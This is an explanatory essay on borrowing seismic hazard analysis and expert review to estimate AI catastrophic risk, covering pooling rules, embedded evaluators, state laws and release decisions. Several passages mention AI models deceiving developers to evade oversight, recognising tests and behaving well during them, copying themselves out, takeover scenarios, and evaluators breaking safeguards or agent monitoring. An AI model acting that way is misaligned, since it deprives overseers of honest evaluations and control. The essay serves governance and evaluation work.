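| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
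| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert claims to know the odds, while the second has almost no evidence either way, which a policymaker would want to know. But the formula is only one way to turn the second expert's answer into a probability. Splitting that expert's ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give nearly 50%.

Lohn applies this to a study in which a group concerned about AI gave a 25% probability of existential catastrophe and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Both groups could mathematically have the same Belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they saw against a catastrophe. But the study's description of their reasons suggests that they differed in other ways too. The concerned group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent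 one, and put more trust in long theoretical arguments. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Lohn calls the event both "existential catastrophe" and "extinction", but humanity could survive an existential catastrophe and permanently lose control of its future.

Combining experts' estimates is no simpler with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each expert assigns the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If each expert assigns the remainder to no catastrophe, the conflict between them is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.29. Yager's rule treats this conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left, which gives a Belief and a Plausibility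 of 4.2%.

Both rules also assume that the experts are independent, so two experts who are each at most 20% certain can produce a combined Belief of 32%. AI researchers read the same papers, so they are as unlikely to be independent as earth scientists are. Lohn recommends the logarithmic pool instead for experts who share their evidence. Lohn concedes that the various rules can give paradoxical results, that none is always best, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities.

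Other fields have been slow to adopt such methods. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, began their review with about 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods still predominate and that alternatives have had limited use in practice. They consider evidence-based methods like Lohn's particularly suitable for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

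A stronger reply to Lohn is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states one. Suppose releasing a model would bring 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 10 units of harm. On average, release is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below 10%. A Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% fall on either side of 10%, so they don't determine whether to release the model. A developer that releases it is acting as if the probability were below 10%. A cautious developer could decide by Plausibility, but would then be treating 32% as the probability.

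Seismic hazard analysts express greater ignorance with wider probability distributions. Lohn objects that such distributions impose a shape that the evidence rarely justifies. The criticism is fair when someone draws a smooth curve out of habit, but less so when a team builds the distribution from specific models and explains the weight it gives each one.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. If two developers rated the evidence the same way but gave different probabilities, they would know they were filling the same gap in the evidence with different assumptions.

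## Which parts of the process could AI developers use?

A seismic hazard study combines a method of calculation with a method of organising experts, and AI developers could adopt one without the other. The calculation requires a widely accepted account of how a disaster happens, whereas experts can judge rival views fairly with less agreement at the start.

In its 2018 guidelines, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends the SSHAC process for other natural hazards. The Commission sees the use of the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan as a sign that the process does not depend on American regulation. It does not claim that the process also applies to technology. Any adaptation to AI is therefore inferred from how the process works for earthquakes, except where a developer, evaluator or law already does something similar.

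### The calculation without the process

Engineers have already used the calculation for more than natural hazards. Todowede (2026), in *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis*, applied it to the British power grid, whose alternating current should stay close to 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). When a large power station fails, the frequency drops, and at 48.8 Hz automatic relays start disconnecting customers. About a million customers lost power this way in August 2019.

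In the grid study, power stations and cables from other countries take the place of faults. The amount of power suddenly lost corresponds to magnitude, and a model of how far the frequency then falls replaces the ground-motion formula. Todowede kept three things from the seismic method: the sum over all sources, the division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and a weighted logic tree, here with 324 paths. The mean estimate had the frequency falling below 49.2 Hz about once in five years. The 95th percentile of the annual rate was 53 times the 5th.

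Applying the seismic method to the grid also required three changes that AI would require too. The method had to account for conditions that vary by the hour, whereas the ground under a nuclear plant barely changes. It also had to allow for several power stations failing together. Finally, the operator can intervene after a failure, so Todowede included the safety measures in the calculation and ran it with and without them. Fast reserves and automatic disconnection together cut the estimated rate of frequency drops below 49.2 Hz by 77%.

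Todowede did not carry over the SSHAC process. The paper has one author, an employee of the grid's operator writing in a personal capacity, and describes no workshops or review panel. A panel might have noticed that the paper gives 0.213 a year as both the mean rate across all 324 paths and the rate for the central parameter values, but elsewhere gives 0.113 for the single central path.

Todowede could check the model against public records, including 283 past incidents and twelve years of second-by-second frequency measurements. Even so, the model predicted 2.26 falls below 49.5 Hz a year, about 13 times the recorded rate. Todowede suggests that the model may be too cautious at this level, the grid may have changed, or the model and the record may count events differently. AI developers have no comparable record of near-catastrophes and no equivalent of power-grid physics. A SSHAC study's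 way of organising disagreement is likely to be more useful to them than its equations, at least at first.

### Separating advocates from judges

Separating proponent experts from evaluator experts works if the evaluators lose little personally by giving up a favourite model, and if the sponsor does not interfere with the weights. Under the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines, once a study has begun, a sponsor may answer questions and change the schedule or the list of products, but should not otherwise intervene.

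An AI developer that rates its own models fills all three roles. It pays for the assessment, argues that the model is safe enough and decides how much weight the argument deserves. Its employees may also own shares that gain value if the model goes on sale.

The seismic guidelines offer little help with this problem. Their main remedy, making experts aware of bias, can only work on people who want to be accurate. The agency distinguishes unintended biases from motivational bias, which is a deliberate attempt to affect the outcome, and does not claim that awareness cures motivational bias. It advises studies to document conflicts of interest, but not necessarily to exclude the people who have them. This is a weak safeguard even for earthquake studies, as PG&E showed when it let one of its own employees coordinate the technical work on Diablo Canyon.

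AI developers would need a stricter rule under which their employees could serve as proponents, or as resource experts who explain data without judging it, but never as evaluators. Anthropic has accepted part of this principle. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company's conditions for outside evaluators include having no stake in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it.

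Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consultancy, as its first named embedded evaluator fits poorly with those conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. At least one of them, METR, could afford to do so, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

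Showing experts only relative results, a precaution against anchoring used in seismic studies, could also help. AI evaluators could learn that one assumption triples the risk without learning whether the total would stop a release. This would do less to prevent deliberate bias, since anyone who wants the release knows to argue for lower estimates.

### A shared body of evidence

Every evaluator in a SSHAC study sees the same data. That is fairly easy to arrange for earthquakes, because fault maps and recordings are mostly public, and sponsors who pay for new trenches or boreholes lose little by sharing the results. Evidence about an AI model is often secret, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as training methods, would help competitors.

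Rival developers could let an intermediary see what they will not show one another. METR played this role for its first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI agents deliberately cause harm inside an AI company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which of their secrets METR could publish, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions.

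In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff, including company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Clubic adds that Anthropic generally withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will try to share it when the stakes are high enough. Other METR employees cannot see this group's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

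The barrier makes sense for protecting one company's secrets, but it would hinder a pooled estimate. If one METR team knew only Anthropic's evidence and another only OpenAI's, nobody could tell whether the companies' estimates differed because of their models or their assumptions. A joint study would need a small team with permission from every developer to see all the relevant evidence and compare it.

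Such a team would be an obvious target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The team could reduce the risk by working on the developers' premises and taking away only its judgements and the reasons for them.

Seismic evaluators also gather evidence by talking to experts. They can ask a geologist how confident she is in her map and expect a frank answer. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, other employees may now say less to outside evaluators,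 so a joint study would need written protection for people who answer its questions.

Competition law is another difficulty. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A neutral body that collected evidence from each developer separately would probably attract less suspicion than a meeting where rivals shared evidence, but it would not settle the legal question.

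### Rival theories with no common model

Earth scientists disagree about faults and ground motion, but they share an account of how earthquakes cause shaking, so they can represent a dispute about the length of a rupture as one fork of a logic tree. People who study AI risk do not have such an account. Those who expect a misaligned system to seize control suddenly disagree with those who expect a series of worsening accidents about what the forks should be.

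Some parts of the problem have an agreed order, such as the steps of an attack that uses an AI model. METR's Frontier Risk Report divides the danger from AI agents into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would have the chance). Evaluators could give rival estimates for each part of such a breakdown even if they disagreed about the rest.

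For the deeper disputes, the first branches of the logic tree could be the competing theories, each with its own later steps. Proponents of each theory would help build its branch, and evaluators would set the weights. The study would then represent the theory of sudden takeover in its own terms instead of treating it as a chain of accidents.

The tree would still leave out routes that nobody has thought of. Suppose evaluators put 90% of the weight on known routes, which together give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and 10% on their list being badly incomplete. If the risk is also 0.1% in that second case, the total is 0.1%. If it is 5%, the total is 0.59%, and almost all of that comes from the branch they know least about. Seismologists have the same problem with undiscovered faults, but they can assume that scattered earthquakes occur across a region at a rate that fits the record of past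 ones. An AI study should report the figure for known routes separately, so that readers can see how much of the total is a guess about unknown ones.

If this is too ambitious, a weaker agreement could still be useful. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish estimates used to predict a catastrophe from estimates that help groups coordinate. Agreeing on an upper or lower bound may be enough for coordination. Developers whose theories gave 0.1%, 2% and 30% would agree that the risk was no lower than 0.1%. Such a bound is much less than the center, body and range that a SSHAC study has to capture.

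All of this requires developers to estimate the risk of the same event. Recent state laws define one, though not for this purpose. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* sets out the definition of catastrophic risk that Illinois adopted in July 2026. A single incident must cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded its developer's or user's control. California uses the same thresholds, while New York sets the number of people at 100.

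The Illinois definition would make a practical starting point, because the largest developers must deal with it anyway. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that from 2028 they will have to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new model. But the definition covers events far smaller than human extinction and excludes harm that builds up gradually, so developers who agreed on the probability of such an event might still disagree about the outcomes that worry them most.

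### Weights that an outsider can check

An outside reviewer can check the weights in a SSHAC study only if the team publishes both the weights and its reasons for them. Seismic teams usually have no motive to hide either.

The grid study shows how useful this is. Todowede gave 60% of the weight to a detailed simulation of the grid and 40% to a simpler formula. The simulation's average error on the 283 incidents was less than a quarter of the uncorrected formula's, so a reader might reasonably think it deserves 80%. With the other assumptions at their central values, the simulation alone gives a rate of 0.135 a year for falls below 49.2 Hz, and the formula alone gives 0.057. Raising the simulation's weight to 80% would increase the weighted rate by only about 15%, so the reader could safely turn to a more important question.

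An easy first step would be for developers to agree on what probabilities they mean by words such as "low". Rowe and Beard cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments and uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of 0–10%. They also warn that policymakers and journalists tend to turn such ranges into single numbers. For AI, a range that wide would hide most of the disagreement, so developers would need finer divisions at the low end, such as 0.1–1% and 0.01–0.1%.

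Secrecy makes it harder to publish evidence than weights. A developer could publish the logic tree, its weights and a summary of each reason, and let a cleared reviewer check the confidential evidence. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deception, has negotiated something similar with OpenAI. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how removing it affects the conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

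The law could discourage developers from publishing numerical estimates, however. From January 2027, Illinois prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A company's lawyers may prefer "low" to "0.3%", because it is harder to prove a vague word false. Developers who published a distribution with their reasons for it would be less legally exposed than those who published one confident figure, because they would have stated their uncertainty, though a court might not agree.

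### A review panel throughout the work

Continuous review works for earthquakes if the panel has access from the start and enough qualified members who did not build the model.

AI companies have begun to allow outside review, but much of it comes late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Its review of the February report appeared in May, in an original and an updated version. The updated version anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and METR included an appendix on what had changed between the two reviews. This exchange resembles the one between a SSHAC team and its panel, except that most of it took place after Anthropic had published its rating.

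Reviewing an early version is not enough either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a way around them within six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. A SSHAC panel's closing letter covers the finished hazard model, so the equivalent for AI would cover the version the developer releases, including its safeguards.

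METR's access to Anthropic comes closest to continuous review. METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR is the only organisation with this status. Other evaluators have less access, and some, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

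OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's tests of alignment, and cannot make public its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

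Zvi welcomes the four assessors' work but points out that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor who can look only at agreed topics cannot write the kind of letter that a seismic panel writes about a whole study, because the panel has to be able to question any part of it.

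Staffing is a problem at both companies. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a leading AI developer and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Reviewers also come from the same few organisations. If METR reviewed each company separately and then supplied the panel for a joint study, it would be reviewing its own earlier judgements.

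Earthquake specialists are scarce too, so the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not require every panel member to have every skill, as long as the group as a whole does. It also expects most projects to include some people who have never worked on a SSHAC study, because otherwise the supply of qualified people would not grow. A panel for AI could combine a few people who know the models well with statisticians, computer security specialists and engineers who have assessed the risks of nuclear plants. The outsiders would depend on the AI specialists for technical facts, but they could recognise when the weight given to an estimate was unsupported.

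### Who has to take notice?

The panel's letter matters in seismic studies because the sponsor needs a regulator's approval. If a study follows the guidelines, the NRC expects to review it faster and to be more likely to accept it, though it does not promise acceptance. Plant owners therefore have a reason, with no equivalent for AI developers, to pay for several years of work that may produce an unwelcome answer.

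The existing arrangements differ in what they cover and in how far anyone can enforce them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Examine risks, incidents and safety practices | Private agreement |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Examine agreed questions about models and safeguards | Private agreements |
| White House accord | Check whether controls and monitoring work | None; companies may withdraw |
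| Illinois law | Audit compliance with the developer's own safety framework each year from 2028 | Attorney general can bring civil cases |
| California laws of autumn 2026 | Go through a state process for validating AI auditors | State law |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. It also lets each company choose its auditor and does not set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

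The White House has since added dates, after a meeting on 3 December. It announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A board committee could receive a panel's letter much as a seismic sponsor does. But it answers to the company's shareholders, who may profit from a release, and it can ignore the letter without the company losing a licence.

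The accord also commits the companies to regular meetings on standards and best practice. They could use these meetings to agree on a common event to assess, the meaning of their risk ratings and the rules for a joint panel. This would extend the accord, which does not mention any of these topics.

An Illinois law offers a stronger starting point. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. National Law Review describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such companies' safety practices. The public will see redacted summaries, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports.

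These audits check whether a company did what its safety framework promised, not whether it estimated the risk well. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accountants. The comparison fits because an accountant can confirm that a company followed its lending rules without knowing how many loans will fail. So an auditor could approve a carefully documented framework that is based on a poor risk estimate.

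Developers could, however, use the law to bind themselves to a joint study. Each framework has to explain how the company uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks, and the company has to comply with what it writes. If several developers wrote into their frameworks that they would take part in a joint study and publish the panel's letter, auditors would have to check that they had done so. The attorney general could then act against a company that dropped out without changing its framework. A company could change its framework, but it would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days.

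Congress may go further. Crowell & Moring reported in October that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent third-party evaluation. But until an official must accept or reject a risk estimate before a release, the main pressure on developers will come from one another and from the public.

### Keeping an estimate current

A seismic hazard estimate can last ten years or more because faults change much more slowly than the science does. The estimate also has no effect on earthquakes. AI models change within months, and developers may change their behaviour in response to an AI risk estimate.

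DOE's elicitations at Yucca Mountain each took a year or more, and no company would wait that long to assess a model it will soon replace. AI evaluators have worked much faster on narrow questions. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Such work can update one branch of a tree, but it can't replace the process of deciding what the branches should be.

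American nuclear plant owners share a regional model of earthquake sources. AI developers could similarly share a slowly changing model of the world outside their companies, including how many groups attempt attacks and how well power grids or hospitals withstand them. Each developer would then add the parts that depend on its own AI system and safeguards, and a standing panel would review those parts at every major release.

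In the earlier example of an attack on a city's electricity, the first developer's four steps had probabilities of 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%, for a combined probability of 0.01%. If a new AI model is better at breaking into the grid's controls, raising that step from 10% to 20%, and its safeguards fail 15% of the time instead of 10%, the total rises to 0.03%. The other two numbers still come from the shared risk model, so the panel can spend its time on the two that changed. It would also have to consider whether a more capable AI model would attract more attackers.

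Some changes should also prompt a review of the shared risk model. For earthquakes, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission mentions an unexpectedly large event, a newly discovered fault, or recordings that contradict every current model. For AI, comparable triggers might be an incident that fits none of the routes in the tree, or the discovery that a safeguard had not been working. From 2028, developers covered by the Illinois law will have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life. These incidents include an AI model deceiving its developer to evade oversight, if this happens outside a controlled test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A joint study could treat each such report as a reason to check whether its risk model still holds.

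The estimate's effect on behaviour is harder to handle. Rowe and Beard point out that people who overestimate the chance of a catastrophe may work harder to prevent it, making it less likely. A reassuring estimate could instead lead developers to relax their precautions, making a catastrophe more likely. Either way, the outcome would not show whether the estimate was right when the panel made it.

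A partial solution is to estimate the risk of a stated plan, as Todowede did by running the grid model with and without its safety measures. A panel might conclude that releasing a model now carries a 2% risk and that releasing it after three more months of testing carries 1%. Both estimates can still be right if the developer chooses to wait. But unlike a relay that disconnects customers at 48.8 Hz, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. A rival developer may also respond to the delay by speeding up and releasing its own model within the three months, which a rival grid operator would not do. The panel would have to state its assumptions about the model's behavior under testing and the rival's response.

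## How would a pooled estimate affect a decision that cannot be undone?

To decide how strong to make a plant, an owner needs a hazard curve, a limit on acceptable risk, and a way to turn the curve into a design. In the United States, the nuclear regulator provides the limit and the method.

### From hazard curve to design

The method in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), known as Regulatory Guide 1.208, starts from a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). The NRC calls its 2018 SSHAC guidelines an acceptable way to do one. Analysts report five fractile curves as well as the mean, but only the mean enters the design formula.

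From the mean curve they read two strengths of shaking, one with an annual frequency of exceedance of 1 in 10,000 and one with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. The ratio of the second to the first is A_R. The design ground motion is the first strength multiplied by a design factor:

DF = the larger of 1 and 0.6 × A_R^0.8

The analysts repeat this for many vibration frequencies, because different structures respond to different frequencies. The formula assumes that the hazard curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If A_R is above 4.2, that assumption fails, and the analysts may use 45% of the rarer shaking as the design motion instead.

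The factor is used with the aim that structures and equipment that matter for safety start to deform significantly and permanently no more than once in 100,000 years on average. Such deformation would be ten times rarer than the shaking the formula starts from, and conservative engineering accounts for much of the difference. The NRC assumes that a component built to its criteria has less than about a 1% chance of unacceptable performance at the design motion, and less than about 10% at one and a half times that motion.

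Three invented sites illustrate the factor's effect. All have the same shaking at 1 in 10,000 a year, but the slopes of their hazard curves differ. The last two columns give the expected number of times a component would start to deform in 100,000 years, if it has a 1% chance of doing so at the design motion and just under a 10% chance at 1.5 times that motion.

| Site | Shaking at 1 in 10,000 | Shaking at 1 in 100,000 | Design factor | Design motion | Damage without factor | Damage with factor |
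|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 g | 0.45 g | 1.00 | 0.30 g | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.30 g | 0.75 g | 1.25 | 0.37 g | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.30 g | 1.20 g | 1.82 | 0.55 g | 2.7 | 1.0 |

If engineers designed all three plants for 0.30 g, the plant at Site C would have almost three times the target risk, because shaking far above the design motion is more likely there. The factor brings all three sites to the target or slightly below it.

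A higher seismic hazard estimate usually leads to a stronger plant, not a refused license. If the plant is already operating, the NRC requires further evaluation, as it did after Fukushima, but not necessarily closure. AI developers can also add safeguards before a release, but they have no formula for how much a given safeguard reduces the chance of catastrophe. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to copy, it can't strengthen the safeguards on the copies others have made.

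### Who chose 1 in 100,000?

The target comes from a 2005 standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers, not from the earth scientists who estimate the hazard. The standard applies the target to the most demanding class of nuclear facility, and the NRC's staff adopted that target. The staff's previous guidance took its limit from the median chance of exceeding the design level at 29 fairly recent plants. This made new plants about as safe as recent ones, whether or not the recent ones were safe enough.

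Even the new target is not binding. An applicant may use another method if it can convince the NRC that the method satisfies the regulations. A geologist who thinks that 1 in 100,000 is too lax can argue about the limit in public, but has no reason to express that opinion through the weight given to a fault model. Keeping the hazard estimate separate from the risk limit also lets a reader see whether a design changed because the evidence changed or because the authority accepted more risk.

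The target applies to the start of damage, long before a release of radiation. Engineers can calculate and partly test when steel begins to yield, but the course of a full accident depends on many other factors. A limit for AI could similarly apply to an earlier event that developers can collect data on, such as a safeguard failing under attack. Someone would still have to estimate how often that failure would lead to a catastrophe.

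### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations. So far, the formula appears to still apply to large reactors on the traditional licensing routes, but some applicants may no longer have to use it.

The first change is Part 53, a new, optional licensing route that leaves the older routes in place, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. Applicants who choose it propose their own risk measures and performance objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC still decides whether to grant a licence, but these applicants now propose the standard for judging risk as well as the risk estimate itself.

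The second is a proposal to relax the rules on sites. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* says the present criteria tend to suit large sites for conventional reactors. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the detailed seismic requirements that Regulatory Guide 1.208 helps applicants meet would no longer cover reactors whose worst accidents would have small consequences. A reactor would qualify only if a person at the site boundary would receive less than 25 rem even if nothing reduced the release. The NRC would still consider the seismology of such sites. A reactor whose consequences nobody has determined would stay under the stricter rules, and the same default would be sensible for AI models.

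The same proposal would allow reactors in more densely populated areas if a comparison of risks and benefits to society justified it. Earth scientists can estimate part of the risk for that comparison, but they have no special authority on how much risk a city should accept in return for electricity.

The siting proposal was apparently not yet final in October 2026. That month the NRC completed a rule on reusing government test data, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports. Another rule, published on 3 November, sets deadlines for contested licensing hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Neither rule concerns the seismic formula. The NRC says it already uses clear, data-based thresholds for seismic hazard, but its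 new draft guidance on choosing design values could affect the details.

The agency's capacity may matter more than the wording of its rules, because a limit is of little use if the regulator can't tell whether an applicant has met it. The agency has been losing staff unusually fast, and one of its commissioners, Bradley Crowell, told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced.

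### When the most optimistic developer decides

An American AI developer needs no licence to release a model, so each developer applies its own limit to its own risk estimate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses such decisions. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, without the others' agreement. They all want what is best for everyone, but each judges the step's value with some error. The step happens as soon as the most optimistic person favours it. That person is likely to have overestimated its value, so the group takes harmful steps more often than a single careful person would.

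The risk of a mistaken release grows with the number of developers who can make one. Suppose a release is too dangerous, but each developer has a 10% chance of underestimating the danger enough to go ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases is 27% with three developers, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Real developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are correlated and the chance rises more slowly. If they all made the same error, it would stay at 10%.

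Requiring every developer to agree before anyone could act would create the opposite problem. The developer with the most pessimistic estimate would decide, and the group would reject too many good steps.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest three ways to reduce the unilateralist's curse. People can share their evidence and reasoning before they act. They can correct their own estimates by asking, before acting alone, why everyone else has held back, much as a careful bidder allows for the fact that the winner of an auction has probably overestimated the prize. Or they can defer to the group's judgement, even when they disagree with it. A joint study would help people share evidence and reasoning, and an agreement to follow its result would be a form of deference.

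### Three developers and one limit

Suppose three developers are each considering the same irreversible step. They agree on what would count as a catastrophe and that nobody should take the step if the chance of one is above 0.5%, but they disagree about what the chance is. An independent team evaluates their models and gives each model a weight.

| Model | Chance of catastrophe | Decision alone | Weight | Weight × chance |
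|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 0.1% | Proceed | 0.6 | 0.06% |
| Developer 2 | 1% | Hold back | 0.3 | 0.30% |
| Developer 3 | 10% | Hold back | 0.1 | 1.00% |
| Pooled mean | | | | 1.36% |

Without the study, Developer 1 goes ahead and the other two face the consequences. The study's mean estimate is well above the limit, so if all three comply, nobody proceeds, even though the team found Developer 1's model the most credible.

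Now suppose the team excludes Developer 3's model. The other two weights become two thirds and one third, and the mean falls to 0.4%. All three developers may now proceed, even though the limit and the two remaining estimates haven't changed.

The team could reverse the decision by lowering the model's weight without excluding it. If the other weights keep their ratio of two to one, the mean drops below 0.5% once Developer 3's model has a weight of less than about 1%. Nobody can judge a weight precisely enough to defend 0.9% over 1.2%. When the decision depends on such a small difference, the team should report that the evidence does not settle it.

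The choice of summary matters as much. The weighted median of the three estimates is 0.1%, because Developer 1's model has more than half the weight. The logarithmic pool gives about 0.32%, and either result would permit the step. Whoever sets the limit must therefore specify which summary it applies to, as the NRC does when it bases the design motion on the mean. The developers should agree on the summary before anyone has seen the estimates, since afterward each could favour whichever one gave the answer it wanted.

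### Reviewing the reasons for an exclusion

Excluding a single model can decide the outcome, so the review panel should look hardest at the models that affect the outcome most. The team might drop Developer 3's model because it assumes a system can copy itself to outside computers, and the system in question has no connection through which it could do so. Reviewers can check whether that is true. The team might instead drop the model as speculative because no such catastrophe has ever happened. That objection applies to every model of a first catastrophe, including Developer 1's, and could at most justify a lower weight.

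Pessimistic models need the same scrutiny. If a developer submitted an estimate of 50% to delay its rivals, a weight of just 0.3% would push a mean of 0.4% above the limit. The panel can protect against errors in both directions by publishing the mean with and without each disputed model, here 1.36% and 0.4%. Readers would then know that the permission to proceed depended on a single judgement.

If the step can wait, the developers can look for evidence that helps show which model is right, and the team can change the weights based on what it observes. Suppose they devise a test that the AI system would pass 99% of the time if Developer 1's model is right, 80% if Developer 2's is right and 10% if Developer 3's is right. If the system passes, the weight on Developer 3's model falls from 10% to 1.2%, and the mean falls to 0.47%, just under the limit. If the system fails, the mean rises to about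 6%.

The test's value depends on Developer 3's model predicting a different result. If that model describes a system that recognises tests and behaves well during them, the system might pass 90% of the time even if the model is right. A pass would then reduce the mean only from 1.36% to about 1.3%. The developers would need a test the system could not recognise, or another kind of evidence.

### When everyone shares the same mistake

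Pooling can also make a wrong answer more dangerous. Suppose the team excludes Developer 3's model and that model turns out to be right. Without a pooled estimate, only Developer 1 would have taken the step, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The pooled estimate may lead all three developers to take it. If each step adds an independent 10% chance, the total chance of catastrophe is about 27%.

Before the study, two developers were holding back because they judged the risk differently from Developer 1. Developer 1 went ahead anyway, but the others' caution limited the number of dangerous steps. A shared estimate can remove that protection, just as a shared model of earthquake sources can put the same error into the design of many plants.

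One remedy is to let an estimate below the limit permit the step without requiring it. Developer 3 could accept that the pooled estimate is below 0.5% and still hold back because it believes its own model. This would be hard in a competitive market, where its investors could point to the panel's letter and ask why the company was waiting. The panel can help by explaining in the letter what it excluded and which new findings would make it reconsider. The developers could also take the step one at a time, so that the second and third could learn from the first. This works only if a mistake would become apparent early and in a milder form.

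### What agreement on the risk leaves unsettled

A pooled estimate addresses differences in judgement about the risk, but developers who accept it may still choose differently because they value the outcomes differently. All three might accept the estimate of 1.36%, while one thinks the limit should be 2% because it believes the AI system would save millions of lives through new medicines. More evidence about the danger would not settle that disagreement.

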